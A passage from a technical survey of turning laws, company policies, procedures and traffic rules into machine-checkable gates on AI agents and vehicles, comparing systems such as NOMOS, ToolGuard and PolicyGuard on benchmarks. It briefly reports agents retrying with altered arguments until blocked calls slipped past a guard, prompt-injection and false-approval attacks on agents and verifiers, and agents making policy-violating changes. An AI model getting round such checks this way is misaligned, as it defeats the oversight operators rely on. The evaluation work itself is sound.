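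The violation rate, counted over all responses, fell from 34% to 5% overall. It fell from 58% to 8% on obfuscated prompts, from 42% to 6% on compositional ones and from 2% to zero on ordinary ones. The effect is large, but the test is small, and the researchers chose rules that a program can check from the output. They did not measure overblocking, so an assistant that refused every question about patients would have scored perfectly.

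The short forms of these rules are also less precise than the regulation. The underwriting ban, which the law firm Bricker Graydon reproduces in *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, exempts issuers of certain long-term care policies, but a literal "no genetic data for underwriting" rule would block them. HIPAA also requires the authorization that the patient signs to disclose marketing payments, and checking only the assistant's reply cannot show whether it does.

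### Leaving the policy in English

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) uses prompts instead of formal rules, and draws them from companies' product and design documents rather than laws. A language model copies out the sentences that set limits on an AI application and sorts them into acceptable inputs, inputs to reject, acceptable outputs and forbidden outputs. Another model checks the sorting. The system then adds examples from the same documents and puts everything into a prompt. At run time, a model reads this prompt with each message and returns a verdict and a one-sentence reason. Ordinary code then allows the message, blocks it or raises an alert.

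This approach can handle wording that is hard to formalise. In the paper's human-resources application, the prompt lists email addresses as personal data that must be removed. Yet in one illustration, a message containing `sample@gmail.com` is allowed because the data are supposedly anonymised. A person might agree that this address is a placeholder, but nothing guarantees that the model will treat the next such address the same way.

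Extraction was the weak point. OpenAI's o1, the best of the models tested, found 53.3% of the requirements that security engineers had identified for the human-resources application, and 19.4% for a security operations centre. The other three models each found no more than 18% for either. o1 copied most of its extracted requirements word for word. The engineers deployed both policies after minimal changes, but this is only limited evidence that the policies were complete, because a reviewer can spot a wrong rule in a draft more easily than a missing one.

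With the finished prompts, GPT-4o classified 73% of inputs and 71% of outputs correctly in the human-resources application, and 70% and 68% in the security one. Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, got between 32% and 42% right. Kholkar and Ahuja consider GPT-4o's accuracy highly effective for a first line of defence. That is hard to judge from accuracy alone, because accuracy counts leaking a salary and refusing a harmless question as equal errors. More than a quarter of GPT-4o's verdicts were wrong, and few hospitals would let a classifier with that error rate decide on its own which records to release.

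### Solver-checked graphs and hybrids

*PolicyLLM* describes a system that turns a policy into a decision graph, checks the graph with the solver Z3, applies it to a language model's outputs, and records each decision in a tamper-evident log. On a policy-compliance benchmark, the system had the best recall (0.72) and precision (0.77) of ten methods, but it still missed 28% of positive cases, and 23% of its positive results were wrong. On a separate hallucination benchmark it produced no ungrounded claims, while the comparison systems had rates of 0.20 to 0.55. That benchmark tests for invented facts, so it provides little evidence that the graph matches the policy. As with Policy-to-Tests, the solver can show that the rules are consistent with each other, but not that they match the source.

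These figures can't be used to rank the approaches, because they come from different documents and measure different things. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) offers a more direct comparison. It uses a language model to extract the facts of a case and a conventional solver to apply the policy to them. With objective policies, adding the solver brought significant gains and used a fraction of the tokens. With subjective policies, the benefit was limited because the model gave the solver incorrect facts. Under HIPAA, for example, a solver can help determine whether an authorization has expired, but it can do little to determine whether a tote bag is of "nominal value".

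*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) compiles a policy into a program in which small language models answer narrow questions, while ordinary code extracts exact values and combines the results. During compilation, another process searches for cases where the program departs from the policy and uses them to correct the program. In tests, the compiled programs had higher average accuracy than optimised prompts, task decomposition and generated workflows.

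### Cross-references and definitions

All of these systems have trouble when the meaning of a clause depends on another part of the document. HIPAA's marketing paragraph relies on § 164.501 to define both "marketing" and the kind of payment that the authorization must mention. Under later paragraphs of § 164.508, a signed authorization is invalid if it has expired, the patient has revoked it, or the hospital knows that something material in it is false. A predicate that checks only whether a signed form exists would accept the form in all three cases.

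Definitions can also contain exceptions. The commentary reproduced by Bricker Graydon explains that some communications about a patient's care count as treatment or health care operations, and so need no marketing authorization. Policy-to-Tests gives definitions less weight when it looks for clauses, so it may not pass these exceptions to the model. If so, the resulting gate would block messages that the law allows. Datla and colleagues report this kind of error, in which the pipeline assigned the wrong scope when the key words were in another passage. It also dropped qualifiers, mishandled nested exceptions and confused "may", "should" and "shall".

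A prompt has room for the definitions, but someone has to add them. Kholkar and Ahuja's extraction step copies sentences verbatim, so a phrase such as "as defined in § 164.501" would arrive without the definition. The classifier might then rely on what it learned in training, which could be an older version of the law. In a decision graph, every rule that uses a term could in principle share one definition, provided that the extraction linked them.

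### Amendments

The wording of the marketing paragraph has changed. Guidance from HHS (2002), the US health department, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2007) both refer to marketing that involves "direct or indirect remuneration". The current text uses "financial remuneration" and refers to a definition. A rule extracted from the old wording would keep running after the amendment unless somebody replaced it.

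Policy-to-Tests makes replacing rules fairly cheap. Each rule carries its citation, and processing the whole Privacy Rule again costs about $4, not counting human review. But a search by citation finds only the rules drawn from the amended paragraph. If the department changed the definition of marketing in § 164.501, the search would miss the marketing rule, which comes from a different paragraph whose text would stay the same. Unlike LegalRuleML, the form also has no field for the dates when a rule was in force. And because a language model may fill in the form differently on each run, engineers would have to distinguish changes caused by amendments from random variation.

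Editing one rule in a classifier prompt can change the verdicts on others, because the model reads all the rules together. Kholkar and Ahuja propose, but had not yet built, a process that regenerates the prompt whenever the source documents change and tests each new version against earlier cases before release.

A court can also change the law without changing the text. HHS's *HIPAA Privacy Rule Final Rule to Support Reproductive Health Care Privacy* reports that on 18 June 2025 a federal court in Texas vacated most of a set of HIPAA amendments from 2024. One vacated provision, § 164.509, had required a signed attestation before a hospital released records potentially related to reproductive health care for purposes such as law enforcement. It was still in the eCFR more than a year later. Two of the four cross-references in the opening sentence of eCFR's *§ 164.512 Uses and disclosures* lead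 to vacated provisions. A pipeline that followed them would have an agent demand attestations that the law no longer requires. Discarding the whole set of amendments would also be unsafe, because the court left some of the changes to patients' privacy notices in force.

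## Compiling company policies and operating procedures into gates on tool calls

A company that deploys an agent knows which tools the agent has, and the company's refund or cancellation policy mostly governs calls to those tools. Engineers can therefore enforce more of such a policy through gates than they could of the EU AI Act. They can also run the agent in a simulated company first and count its mistakes.

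### The τ²-bench service desks

Much of this testing uses τ²-bench, a 2025 benchmark by Victor Barres and colleagues that simulates the service desks of an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Each desk has a written policy, a database, and tools that read or change records. One language model plays the agent and another plays a customer with a request, such as cancelling a booking. Afterwards a program compares the database with the correct final state and, for some tasks, also checks what the agent told the customer. The airline desk has 50 tasks and the other two have 114 each. The airline desk is a natural place to test gates because its policy states twice that the booking software does not check the cancellation rules, as *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out.

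An agent often passes a task once and fails it the next time. Researchers therefore repeat each task and report pass^k, the chance that k runs of the same task all succeed. If c of n runs succeeded, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.8 for k = 1, 0.6 for k = 2 and zero for k = 5. On the airline tasks, Reddy and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini without gates fell from 29.6% at k = 1 to 8.0% at k = 5.

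Success rates on the airline tasks can be misleading, because an agent that refused every request could pass up to 48% of them. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) count 24 tasks where the agent should refuse a forbidden request and 26 where it should change a record.

### Four passes from policy to gate

NOMOS, a system built by Yu and colleagues, compiles a policy in four passes. The first splits the document into clauses, and in the second a language model proposes rules. Yu and colleagues used a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, an open model that a company can run on its own hardware, so the policy doesn't have to leave the premises.

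The model picks a predicate from a fixed list and names the tools that the rule should guard, but it does not write code. Ordinary code then determines whether the rule is a prohibition, which blocks a call while the predicate is true, or a precondition, which blocks it until the predicate becomes true. In an earlier version, the model could phrase rules freely, and some of them blocked the case that the policy permitted. Because the model's output varies, NOMOS runs this pass five times and keeps only the rules that a majority of runs produced.

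The third pass checks each candidate against the names and arguments of the available tools. The fourth writes out the surviving rules, each with its source clause, and reports every repair and rejection. One finished airline rule looks like this:

```
type       prohibition
predicate  cabin_is_basic_economy
guards     update_reservation_flights
clause     "Basic economy flights cannot be modified."
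```

People still have to write the predicates (34 for the three desks) and two tables. One table lists the tools that can lift each block, and the other lists the arguments each predicate reads.

While the agent works, the gate evaluates these predicates using only tool results and the customer's messages, not the agent's assertions. If a fact is missing, a precondition blocks the call but a prohibition lets it through, so the compiler defaults to preconditions for confirmations and authorisations.

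### Rules that block their own fulfilment

The retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the customer first, by looking up their ID from an email address or from a name and postcode. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. That included `find_user_id_by_name_zip` and its email counterpart, which are the agent's only means of authentication, so no conversation could have got past the first step. A new employee would understand that the lookups were still allowed, but a gate enforces the rule as written.

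The third pass finds this defect without a solver or another language model. For each rule it does roughly the following:

```
T = the tools the rule names that exist at this desk
if the predicate is "the customer has confirmed":
    keep in T only tools that change records
remove from T any tool without the argument the predicate reads
remove from T any tool that can lift the block
if T is empty: reject the rule
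```

The second removal takes the two lookup tools out of the authentication rule and leaves it guarding ten others. Yu and colleagues counted how often each kind of defect occurred:

| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate rules from five runs | 79 | 53 |
| Blocks the tool that would lift the block | 0 | 4 |
| Demands confirmation for merely reading a record | 5 | 0 |
| Reads an argument that the tool lacks | 8 | 1 |
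| Has a condition that no tool at the desk can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Covers "all tools" and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Total with a structural defect | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |
| Rules enforced | 10 | 5 |

Most of the drop from 79 airline candidates to 10 rules came from merging duplicates, because five runs produce several copies of most rules. NOMOS merged 42 candidates as duplicates and rejected 27, three of them because too few runs had produced them.

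In a separate pool of candidates compiled with all the checks switched off, eight of the 14 airline rules and three of the five retail rules could never work as intended. A larger, frontier model also made such mistakes. Six of its 91 candidates read an argument that their tool lacked. Another of its rules required authentication at the airline desk, which has no tool for authenticating anyone. That rule guarded all 14 airline tools and would have blocked every call.

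These checks establish that a rule can operate, but not that it is faithful to its clause. The basic economy rule above passes all of them, yet it blocks a permitted upgrade. The airline lets basic economy customers upgrade their cabin if they keep the same flights, and the agent uses `update_reservation_flights` for both cabin and flight changes. The rule's source sentence is easy to misread this way because the permission is in a different clause.

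### Replaying old conversations

NOMOS has another test for rules that work but are wrong. It replays recorded conversations of an agent running without a gate, and counts how many of the calls in successful runs each rule would have blocked. A rule that would have blocked most of them is probably mistaken.

This test caught an error in the telecoms policy, which requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler had produced a rule that blocked requests when a bill was overdue, the only time the agent should send one. In the successful runs, the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%). The rule also guarded `resume_line`, which restores a suspended phone line, but would have blocked none of its 44 calls. So the engineers needed to remove the rule only from the payment request tool.

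The test flags any rule that would block at least 90% of a tool's calls. Yu and colleagues set the threshold below 100% because the faulty rule let two requests through, so this case cannot show how well the threshold works elsewhere. The test flagged nothing in the airline or retail rules. It missed the basic economy rule, and the highest rate was for bookings, where five of six calls (83.3%) would have been blocked. A successful run can also contain a forbidden call, so a high rate is only a reason to look at the rule. A company about to deploy its first agent has no conversations to replay.

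### What the gate changed

The researchers counted violations with a separate, hand-written set of 16 airline and 11 retail rules, to avoid grading the gate with its own rules. Gemma 4 was also the agent in these runs.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed calls that change a record | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Violations among them | 234 | 3 | 188 | 40 |
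| Violation rate | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Runs that passed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Runs that passed with no violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The retail desk gives the cleaner comparison, because the agent changed nearly as many records with the gate as without it. Of the 40 violations that remained with the gate, 21 broke one of two clauses that the gate lacked, on where refunds may go and on exchanging an item for itself. The hand-written set originally lacked these clauses too, and a checker can only count violations of clauses that somebody has encoded in it. Before an audit led the researchers to add the two clauses, the measured violation rate with the gate was 3.3%, less than half the final figure.

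At the airline desk, the gate refused 226 attempts, and nearly all the calls that disappeared from the total were forbidden ones. The 47.6% success rate is less reassuring, because an agent could score about the same by refusing everything, although this one made 113 compliant changes. With Llama 3.3 as the agent, the same rules cut executed changes from 413 to 28 in 250 runs, while success rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. At least 89 of the 117 successful runs therefore involved no change to any record. The gate stopped Llama from doing harm, but there is little sign that it helped Llama serve customers who were entitled to a change.

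Gemma's airline gain was statistically significant for two, three and four successes in a row, but not for single runs. Its small retail loss was not significant.

### What counts as a yes

Both policies require the agent to list the details of a change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. This requirement accounted for 61% of the gate's refusals at the airline desk and 84% at the retail desk, so the number of refusals depends heavily on how it is interpreted.

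In NOMOS, each "yes" from the customer authorises one attempt at a tool call. In one airline run, the customer confirmed a booking, the call failed because of a formatting error, and the agent corrected it and tried again. The gate blocked the second attempt because the first had used up the confirmation, so the agent apologised and transferred the customer to a person. Yu and colleagues defend this strict reading and argue that an agent retrying by itself can depart from what the customer approved. That concern is reasonable for a payment, but most customers would be puzzled to be asked again because of a formatting error.

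Under a looser reading, one "yes" covers every change the agent has just announced, and the gate's gain in violation-free retail successes falls from 6.8 percentage points to 0.7. The airline gain remains significant.

Palumbo and colleagues wrote a more permissive confirmation rule when they translated the same airline policy into Datalog. Their rule accepts a "yes" in any earlier customer message and does not tie it to a particular reservation, so a customer's agreement to an extra bag would satisfy the rule for a later cancellation. Both groups' rules for this clause are deterministic, but they would give different verdicts on many of the same calls.

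### Permitted calls that the gate blocks

To check for overblocking, Yu and colleagues showed an LLM judge the refusals that the gate would have made in successful runs. The judge considered 57 of the 109 refused calls permissible. Forty-eight of those depended on how many changes one "yes" covers. Of the other nine, six were retail cases in which the records supported the refusal, and three were the cabin upgrades. The hand-written reference rules contained the same misreading of the basic economy clause as the gate, so they matched all 228 of its airline refusals in a larger comparison and were less useful as an independent check.

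Overblocking was far worse on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote some, including a rule that the agent may act only on targets the user has named. In the Slack tasks, the attack success rate fell from 70.5% to zero, but the agent's success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 90.5% to 14.3%. Office workers routinely ask for, say, a summary of the article that Bob posted, and the agent has to find the link itself. The rule blocks Bob's link just as it would block an attacker's, because the user named neither. In the banking tasks, where users usually name the payee or have paid them before, success on ordinary tasks fell only from 79.2% to 70.8%. Even there, the gate blocked payment of a bill whose account number appeared only on the bill.

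### Validating rules with generated tests

In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) have the language model write program code, which can express more than a fixed list of predicates but is harder to check. Their system, ToolGuard, first links each passage of the policy to the tools it governs. It then writes examples of permitted and forbidden requests. For the airline's cancellation rule, one permitted example is cancelling an economy booking made 18 hours ago, and one forbidden example is cancelling an uninsured economy booking made 36 hours ago. The system turns the examples into software tests, writes a guard for each tool, and revises each guard until it passes the tests or the system runs out of attempts.

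This method's weakness is that the model's reading of the policy shapes both the tests and the code. If the model overlooks the cabin-upgrade exception, it will probably write no test for it, and the faulty guard will pass. Zwerdling and colleagues therefore also wrote 61 tests by hand. Guards written by GPT-4.1 passed an average of 82% of these tests when people had linked the policy to the tools, and 75% when GPT-4o had. On the worst tool, they passed 54%. The guards failed more often on permitted requests than on forbidden ones, which suggests overblocking.

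The first step is also sensitive to the length of the document. Adding irrelevant retail policies before the airline's always lowered the quality of the links between passages and tools, by an amount that depended on the order of the text.

Automatically generated guards raised the success rate on 22 τ-bench airline tasks from 45.0% to 68.5%, and the share of tasks passed in all ten attempts from 22.7% to 50.0%. Reminding the agent of the policy before each action raised that share only to 27.3%. But the customer asks for something forbidden in all 22 tasks, so a guard that blocked everything would score well on them.

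### Datalog and hand-written gates

Palumbo and colleagues check that every requirement in the text has at least one Datalog rule, to catch missing rules, and that the text justifies every rule, to catch invented ones. Neither check is a proof, because a person or a program still has to compare English with logic.

On airline tasks, the gate helped two of the three models tested. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 63.0% to 77.5% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 78.5% to 86.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. On retail tasks, the average rose only from 86.3% to 87.4%. The gate seldom intervened, denying 93 calls in 68 of 600 airline runs, and 52 of those 68 runs still succeeded. In the 33 combinations of model and airline task where the gate blocked something, success rose from 38.6% to 69.7%, while in the other 117 it stayed at 84.8%. This is good evidence that the blocks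 caused the improvement.

The blocked airline calls included 42 ineligible cancellations and 22 attempts to add bags the customer had not requested. Twenty-four of the retail denials were for refunds to the wrong destination, which violate one of the two clauses that NOMOS missed.

Reddy and colleagues wrote four airline gates by hand instead of extracting them. The gates checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation, whether baggage charges were correct, whether the number of passengers had changed, and whether the agent had read a record before altering it. GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave nearly the same gain. GPT-5.2's rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that test.

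The cancellation gate accounted for most of the improvement. In one task the customer lies about when they booked. Agents with the gate passed this task in 16 of 16 runs, and those without it passed at most once in 16, because the gate reads the booking time from the database. The baggage gate had 5% precision, so most of the calls it blocked were correct. When the researchers removed gates one at a time from a slightly larger set, only removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate. So writing rules by hand does not guarantee good rules. The researchers also wrote and tested the gates on the same 50 tasks, so the results may overstate how well the gates work.

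Yu and colleagues compared three rule sets on Gemma. The success rate was 47.6% with NOMOS's ten rules, 46.4% with rules compiled by a frontier model, and 42.8% with the team's 16 hand-written rules. Only the difference between NOMOS's rules and the hand-written ones was significant. Both compiled sets were much cheaper to produce than the hand-written one. NOMOS's set took 40 calls to a local model, and the frontier model's set cost $1.02.

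*LEANGUARD* (2026) describes 45 rules for the three desks, written in the proof language Lean. A model drafted the rules and people corrected them, and two of the final rules are known to be stricter than the policy. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* a model compiled 16 airline rules in a single call, and the compiled rules gave the expected verdict in 32 of 33 hand-written tests. ToolGuard scored lower, but with different models and tests.

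### A language model as the gate

Kang and colleagues found that 29 of the airline policy's 43 requirements depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results. A gate that receives only the proposed call cannot check those 29.

They put this limit in mathematical form. Let *A* be the proposed call, *H* the history before it, and *p(H, A)* the probability that the call complies, given both. If a guard sees only *A*, its lowest possible expected squared error exceeds that of a guard that sees everything by

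E[ Var( p(H, A) | A ) ]

which is the average variation in *p* among histories that lead to the same call. Suppose that half of all identical booking calls follow a "yes" and half do not. The guard that sees only the call can do no better than estimate 0.5 each time, for an error of 0.25. A guard that can read the conversation could reach zero.

Their system, PolicyGuard, gives the whole conversation to a second language model before every call that changes a record. This verifier works through a checklist, then allows the call or blocks it and sends the agent a message about what is missing, such as an offer of insurance. The experiments used the same model for the verifier and the agent. Kang and colleagues also tested ToolGuard. The table shows the share of airline tasks that each agent passed in all four attempts.

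| Agent | Check | All 50 tasks | 24 tasks to refuse | 26 tasks to act on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | none | 46.0% | 75.0% | 19.2% |
| | ToolGuard | 52.0% | 87.5% | 19.2% |
| | PolicyGuard | 58.0% | 100% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none | 72.0% | 95.8% | 50.0% |
| | ToolGuard | 58.0% | 100% | 19.2% |
| | PolicyGuard | 78.0% | 100% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 48.0% | 75.0% | 23.1% |
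| | ToolGuard | 44.0% | 79.2% | 11.5% |
| | PolicyGuard | 60.0% | 100% | 23.1% |

Splitting the tasks this way reveals overblocking that Zwerdling and colleagues' 22 tasks could not. With ToolGuard, Claude refused every forbidden request but reliably completed only five of the 26 legitimate ones, down from 13. Kang and colleagues, who made this comparison, built a rival system. They state that ToolGuard's guards never receive the conversation, whereas Zwerdling and colleagues list it among a guard's inputs, so the version tested may be weaker than the one in the original paper. Developers can already use some version of ToolGuard, which Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* offers as a component for building agents.

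PolicyGuard's gains came mostly from better refusals and were small elsewhere. With GPT-5.4, the share of tasks passed in all four attempts rose from 59.6% to 60.5% at the retail desk and from 19.3% to 20.2% at the telecoms desk.

The verifier is also a language model that a customer can try to mislead. When customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their request, GPT-5.4 with the verifier reliably refused in 87.5% of the tasks, down from 100% but still above the 75% without a verifier. Each check also requires a model call. Yu and colleagues built their own version of PolicyGuard and found that it made 347 extra calls in 250 airline runs and lengthened the average run by 74% compared with NOMOS, whose decisions take about three microseconds. The two systems' success rates did not differ significantly, except when the verifier was a small local model, which did clearly worse.

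Deterministic gates that read the conversation can miss requests and confirmations that are phrased in unexpected words. Kang and colleagues point out that Palumbo and colleagues' airline rules recognise both by searching for keywords. In AgentDojo's travel tasks, a user asked the agent to "add an event" to a calendar, and NOMOS blocked it because "add" was not among the verbs it counted as a request. An engineer could combine the two methods by having code check dates, amounts and fare classes and asking a model only whether the customer agreed.

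### Procedures with many steps

A standard operating procedure describes a whole job, such as closing an account or releasing software. It sets out the steps, their order, and the conditions for moving from one to the next. An agent that makes only permitted calls can still get the job wrong.

Zekun Li and colleagues built a benchmark for such procedures in 2025, first called AgentOrca and later SOPBench. It states each constraint both in the agent's prompt and as a program that determines the right outcome, so it can score an agent without a human or an LLM judge. Zwerdling and colleagues report that the agents passed between 31% and 69% of the tasks across five domains. Those agents are now old, but part of the difficulty is that small error rates compound over many conditions. If an agent handles each condition correctly 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all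 of ten conditions right in 74% of runs and all of 20 in 54%. A gate helps because it checks the twentieth condition as reliably as the first, provided that all 20 rules are correct.

The final database doesn't show whether an agent made its calls in the required order. If an airline agent cancels a booking without first looking it up, and the cancellation happens to be correct, the benchmark counts a success. Kang and colleagues measured how often agents changed a record after skipping a required lookup, on tasks where they should act. Without a verifier, the rate was 33.8% for GPT-5.4 and 14.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. PolicyGuard lowered these rates to 29.1% and 4.2%, but ToolGuard raised them to 38.5% and 35.5%. Kang and colleagues suggest that when ToolGuard blocked a call, agents changed the arguments and retried until a call got through without the lookup.

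Palumbo and colleagues built two gates that enforce order directly. The first controls a coding agent that wants to publish its changes to a shared repository. Three scans must pass beforehand, one for leaked passwords and keys, one for insecure code, and one for vulnerable dependencies if the agent has altered the list of them. Each scan must also come after the edits that it is supposed to cover. The rule for insecure code is short:

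```
UncoveredBySast(e) :- RecentEdit(e, _, _), not CoveredBySast(e).
Deny(a) :- IsPush(a), UncoveredBySast(_).
```

The gate counts an edit as covered only if its event record shows a passing scan that depends on that edit, so the agent cannot pass the gate by scanning first and editing afterwards. In a demonstration, the agent wrote a search function that was open to attack through its database query. The code passed its own tests, but the gate blocked publication. The agent then ran the missing scan, which found the flaw, and fixed it. Another rule blocks all editing once 1,000 lines have gone unscanned, because recent errors are easier to trace. The demonstration shows that such a procedure can be enforced, but does not measure how often it succeeds.

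The second gate applies to five agents that work together to judge whether a type of drug is linked to a medical outcome. In each session, an agent needs a supervisor's approval before it reads drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration. Without the gate, the agents made 40 unapproved requests in 15 runs. They made none with it, because blocked agents obtained approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct both with and without the gate, and the gate increased the average run from 59 to 67 seconds.

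In τ²-bench's telecoms tasks, the agent has no tool for certain actions and must get the customer to perform them. Kang and colleagues therefore consider these tasks an especially clear test of workflow order. They designed PolicyGuide, which represents the procedure as a graph, for this kind of task. A gate can block the agent's next tool call until the customer has acted, but it cannot make the agent ask the customer to act.

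A gate also won't warn an agent that a permitted step rules out a later one. The retail desk allows the items in an order to be modified only once, and then locks the order. If a customer wants to swap a lamp and correct the delivery address, the agent has to change the address first. If it starts with the lamp, the gate permits the swap, but the address change then fails. Yu and colleagues saw agents make this mistake with and without the gate.

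Rules can also block each other. Suppose one rule requires a refund reference before the agent may close a complaint, and another requires a closed complaint before the agent may issue the refund that creates the reference. Each rule makes sense alone, and each would pass NOMOS's checks, which examine deadlocks one rule at a time. Yu and colleagues confirmed that their gate loads a pair of rules with this flaw without reporting an error. To catch the flaw before it affects a customer, engineers would have to search for at least one permitted route through the whole procedure.

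## Traffic law and automated vehicles

An automated vehicle acts through its steering, accelerator and brakes, so its constraints apply to movements instead of tool calls. The refund and airline gates could read most of their facts from a database, but a vehicle has to infer from sensors and a map which lane it is in, what the line beside it means and how fast the car ahead is going. A gate also cannot keep a vehicle safe just by refusing an action, because a car at 100 km/h is still moving after the refusal.

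### Four steps from statute to formula

Researchers first formalized traffic law by hand. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues formalized rules for German motorways in four steps. First, they collected the relevant passages from the German traffic code (StVO), the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions, and took advice from lawyers. Second, they rewrote each rule as a precise sentence in ordinary language, so that lawyers could still check it. One paragraph of law can yield several such sentences, as with § 4(1) of the StVO, which covers both following distance and when a driver may brake. Third, they defined predicates. Fourth, they combined these into formulas in metric temporal logic.

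The rule on following distance shows how much the engineers had to add. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, quote it in translation. A driver "must, as a rule, keep a sufficient distance" from the vehicle ahead, which means enough to stop safely even if that vehicle suddenly brakes or stops. In the notation used earlier for refunds, Maierhofer and colleagues' formula is roughly:

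□ ∀o ( same_lane(o) ∧ in_front(o) ∧ ¬◆[0,3s] starts_cutting_in(o) → safe_distance(o) )

So at every moment, the car must keep a safe distance from every vehicle *o* ahead of it in its lane, unless *o* began to cut in during the past three seconds. The predicate `safe_distance` is true when the gap is larger than

d = v² / 2b − vₒ² / 2bₒ + v·t

Here *v* is the car's speed, *b* its maximum deceleration and *t* its reaction time, while *v*ₒ and *b*ₒ are the speed and maximum deceleration of the vehicle ahead. The first term is the car's braking distance, the second is the braking distance of the vehicle ahead, and the third is the distance the car travels before its brakes act.

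The car can measure the speeds, but the engineers had to choose the other numbers. They set the reaction time to 0.3 seconds, the car's hardest braking to 10 m/s², the other vehicle's to 10.5 m/s², and the time for restoring the gap after a cut-in to three seconds. If both vehicles travel at 108 km/h, the formula requires a gap of 11 metres. With a reaction time of one second, which Esterle and colleagues used, it requires 32 metres. If the car could brake at only 8 m/s², perhaps because of worn tyres, the gap would grow from 11 metres to 22. All of these gaps come from the same legal sentence. The formula also replaces the words "as a rule", which allow exceptions in general, with a single exception for cut-ins.

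Other rules needed numbers too. Maierhofer and colleagues defined congestion as at least three vehicles ahead in the same lane moving at 10 km/h or less. Esterle and colleagues found no legal figure for dense traffic, so they used eight vehicles within 20 metres. For the rule that a driver may overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed, they took a difference of 10 km/h from a court ruling about trucks and applied it to cars as well.

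### Testing the rules on recorded traffic

Both groups checked their formulas against recordings of human drivers. Maierhofer and colleagues used more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from recordings of German motorways.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Safe distance | 62.9% |
| Speed limits | 77.9% |
| No unnecessary braking | 94.9% |
| All the rules tested | 36.6% |

A low compliance figure can mean that people break the law or that the formula is wrong. The safe-distance formula assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which is generous to the driver, but the required gap still grows quickly when a car approaches a slower one. At 126 km/h behind a lorry doing 90 km/h, it is 42 metres, and many drivers probably come closer than that before they change lanes. A high figure can also be misleading. Every vehicle obeyed the ban on U-turns and reversing, but only because nobody in the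 recordings attempted either.

For this rule, Esterle and colleagues measured the share of time instead of the share of vehicles, and found that drivers were too close for about 8% of the time in a German recording and 4% in a Chinese one. The 37% of vehicles that failed in the other study is a much higher figure, but it includes drivers who followed too closely for only one second, which would hardly affect a share of time. About a quarter of lane changes left too little room for the vehicle behind.

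The recordings also helped Esterle and colleagues find mistakes in their predicates. They note that a rule nearly everyone seems to break is probably wrong. The replay of old customer conversations in NOMOS relies on the same reasoning. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, later extended the manual method to intersections with and without signals.

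### Checking a manoeuvre before the car makes it

Formal traffic rules can also be used to check a language model's choice of manoeuvres before a car carries them out. In *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), the model reads a description of the road and the surrounding vehicles and returns a ranked list of actions, such as stopping in the current lane. Software turns each action into a temporal formula and combines it with the traffic rules, including the one on safe distance.

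The software then calculates which positions and speeds the car could reach at each future step without hitting anything or violating the combined formula. If this set becomes empty within the planning period, the software rejects the action and checks the next one on the list. If no action passes, or the model's output arrives too late, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the predictions of what other road users will do. The calculated set is also slightly larger than the true one, because the exact set is usually too hard to compute, so a non-empty set doesn't strictly prove that a safe and legal path exists.

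### Language models as translators

In *TR2MTL*, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) gave GPT-4 two examples and had it translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic. GPT-4 translated 72.9% of the rules correctly when the examples included step-by-step reasoning, and 43.8% when they didn't. Those percentages match 35 and 21 rules out of 48, presumably because two of the dataset's 50 rules served as the examples. The most common error was a wrong logical connective. A duty that applies "at roundabouts and crossroads", for example, needs an "or" in the formula because a car can't be at both at once.

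The researchers removed much of the vagueness from the rules before giving them to the model. The StVO allows only a speed at which the driver stays in constant control, and they replaced such wording with terms like "speed less than max_speed_limit". A car on an icy road can satisfy that version and still break the law. The accuracy score can't detect this kind of error, because it compares the model's formula with the simplified rule.

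Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, left the vague wording in. Their 20 rules come from German court decisions about the solid white line on a road. The first states that a driver on a road with such a line must not use the oncoming lane to overtake. A hasty translation into Prolog might be:

```
prohibited(overtake(Car, Other)) :- solid_white_line(Road).
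```

This would also stop a car from passing a motorcycle without leaving its lane. Another of the 20 rules allows such a pass if the car doesn't touch the line and keeps enough distance from others.

The rule takes for granted that the road has at least two lanes, that the line runs between them and that traffic in the second lane comes the other way. Every driver knows this, but a program needs each fact as a predicate. Zin and colleagues therefore wrote a prompt that leads GPT-4.1 through four stages. The model identifies who may or may not do what, along with any unstated facts. It then describes the scene in words, converts the description into predicates, and writes out the code with an explanation. With shorter variable names, the result is:

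```
prohibited(overtake(Car, Other)) :-
    driving_on(Car, Own), driving_on(Other, Own),
    adjacent(Own, Next), oncoming_lane(Next, Own),
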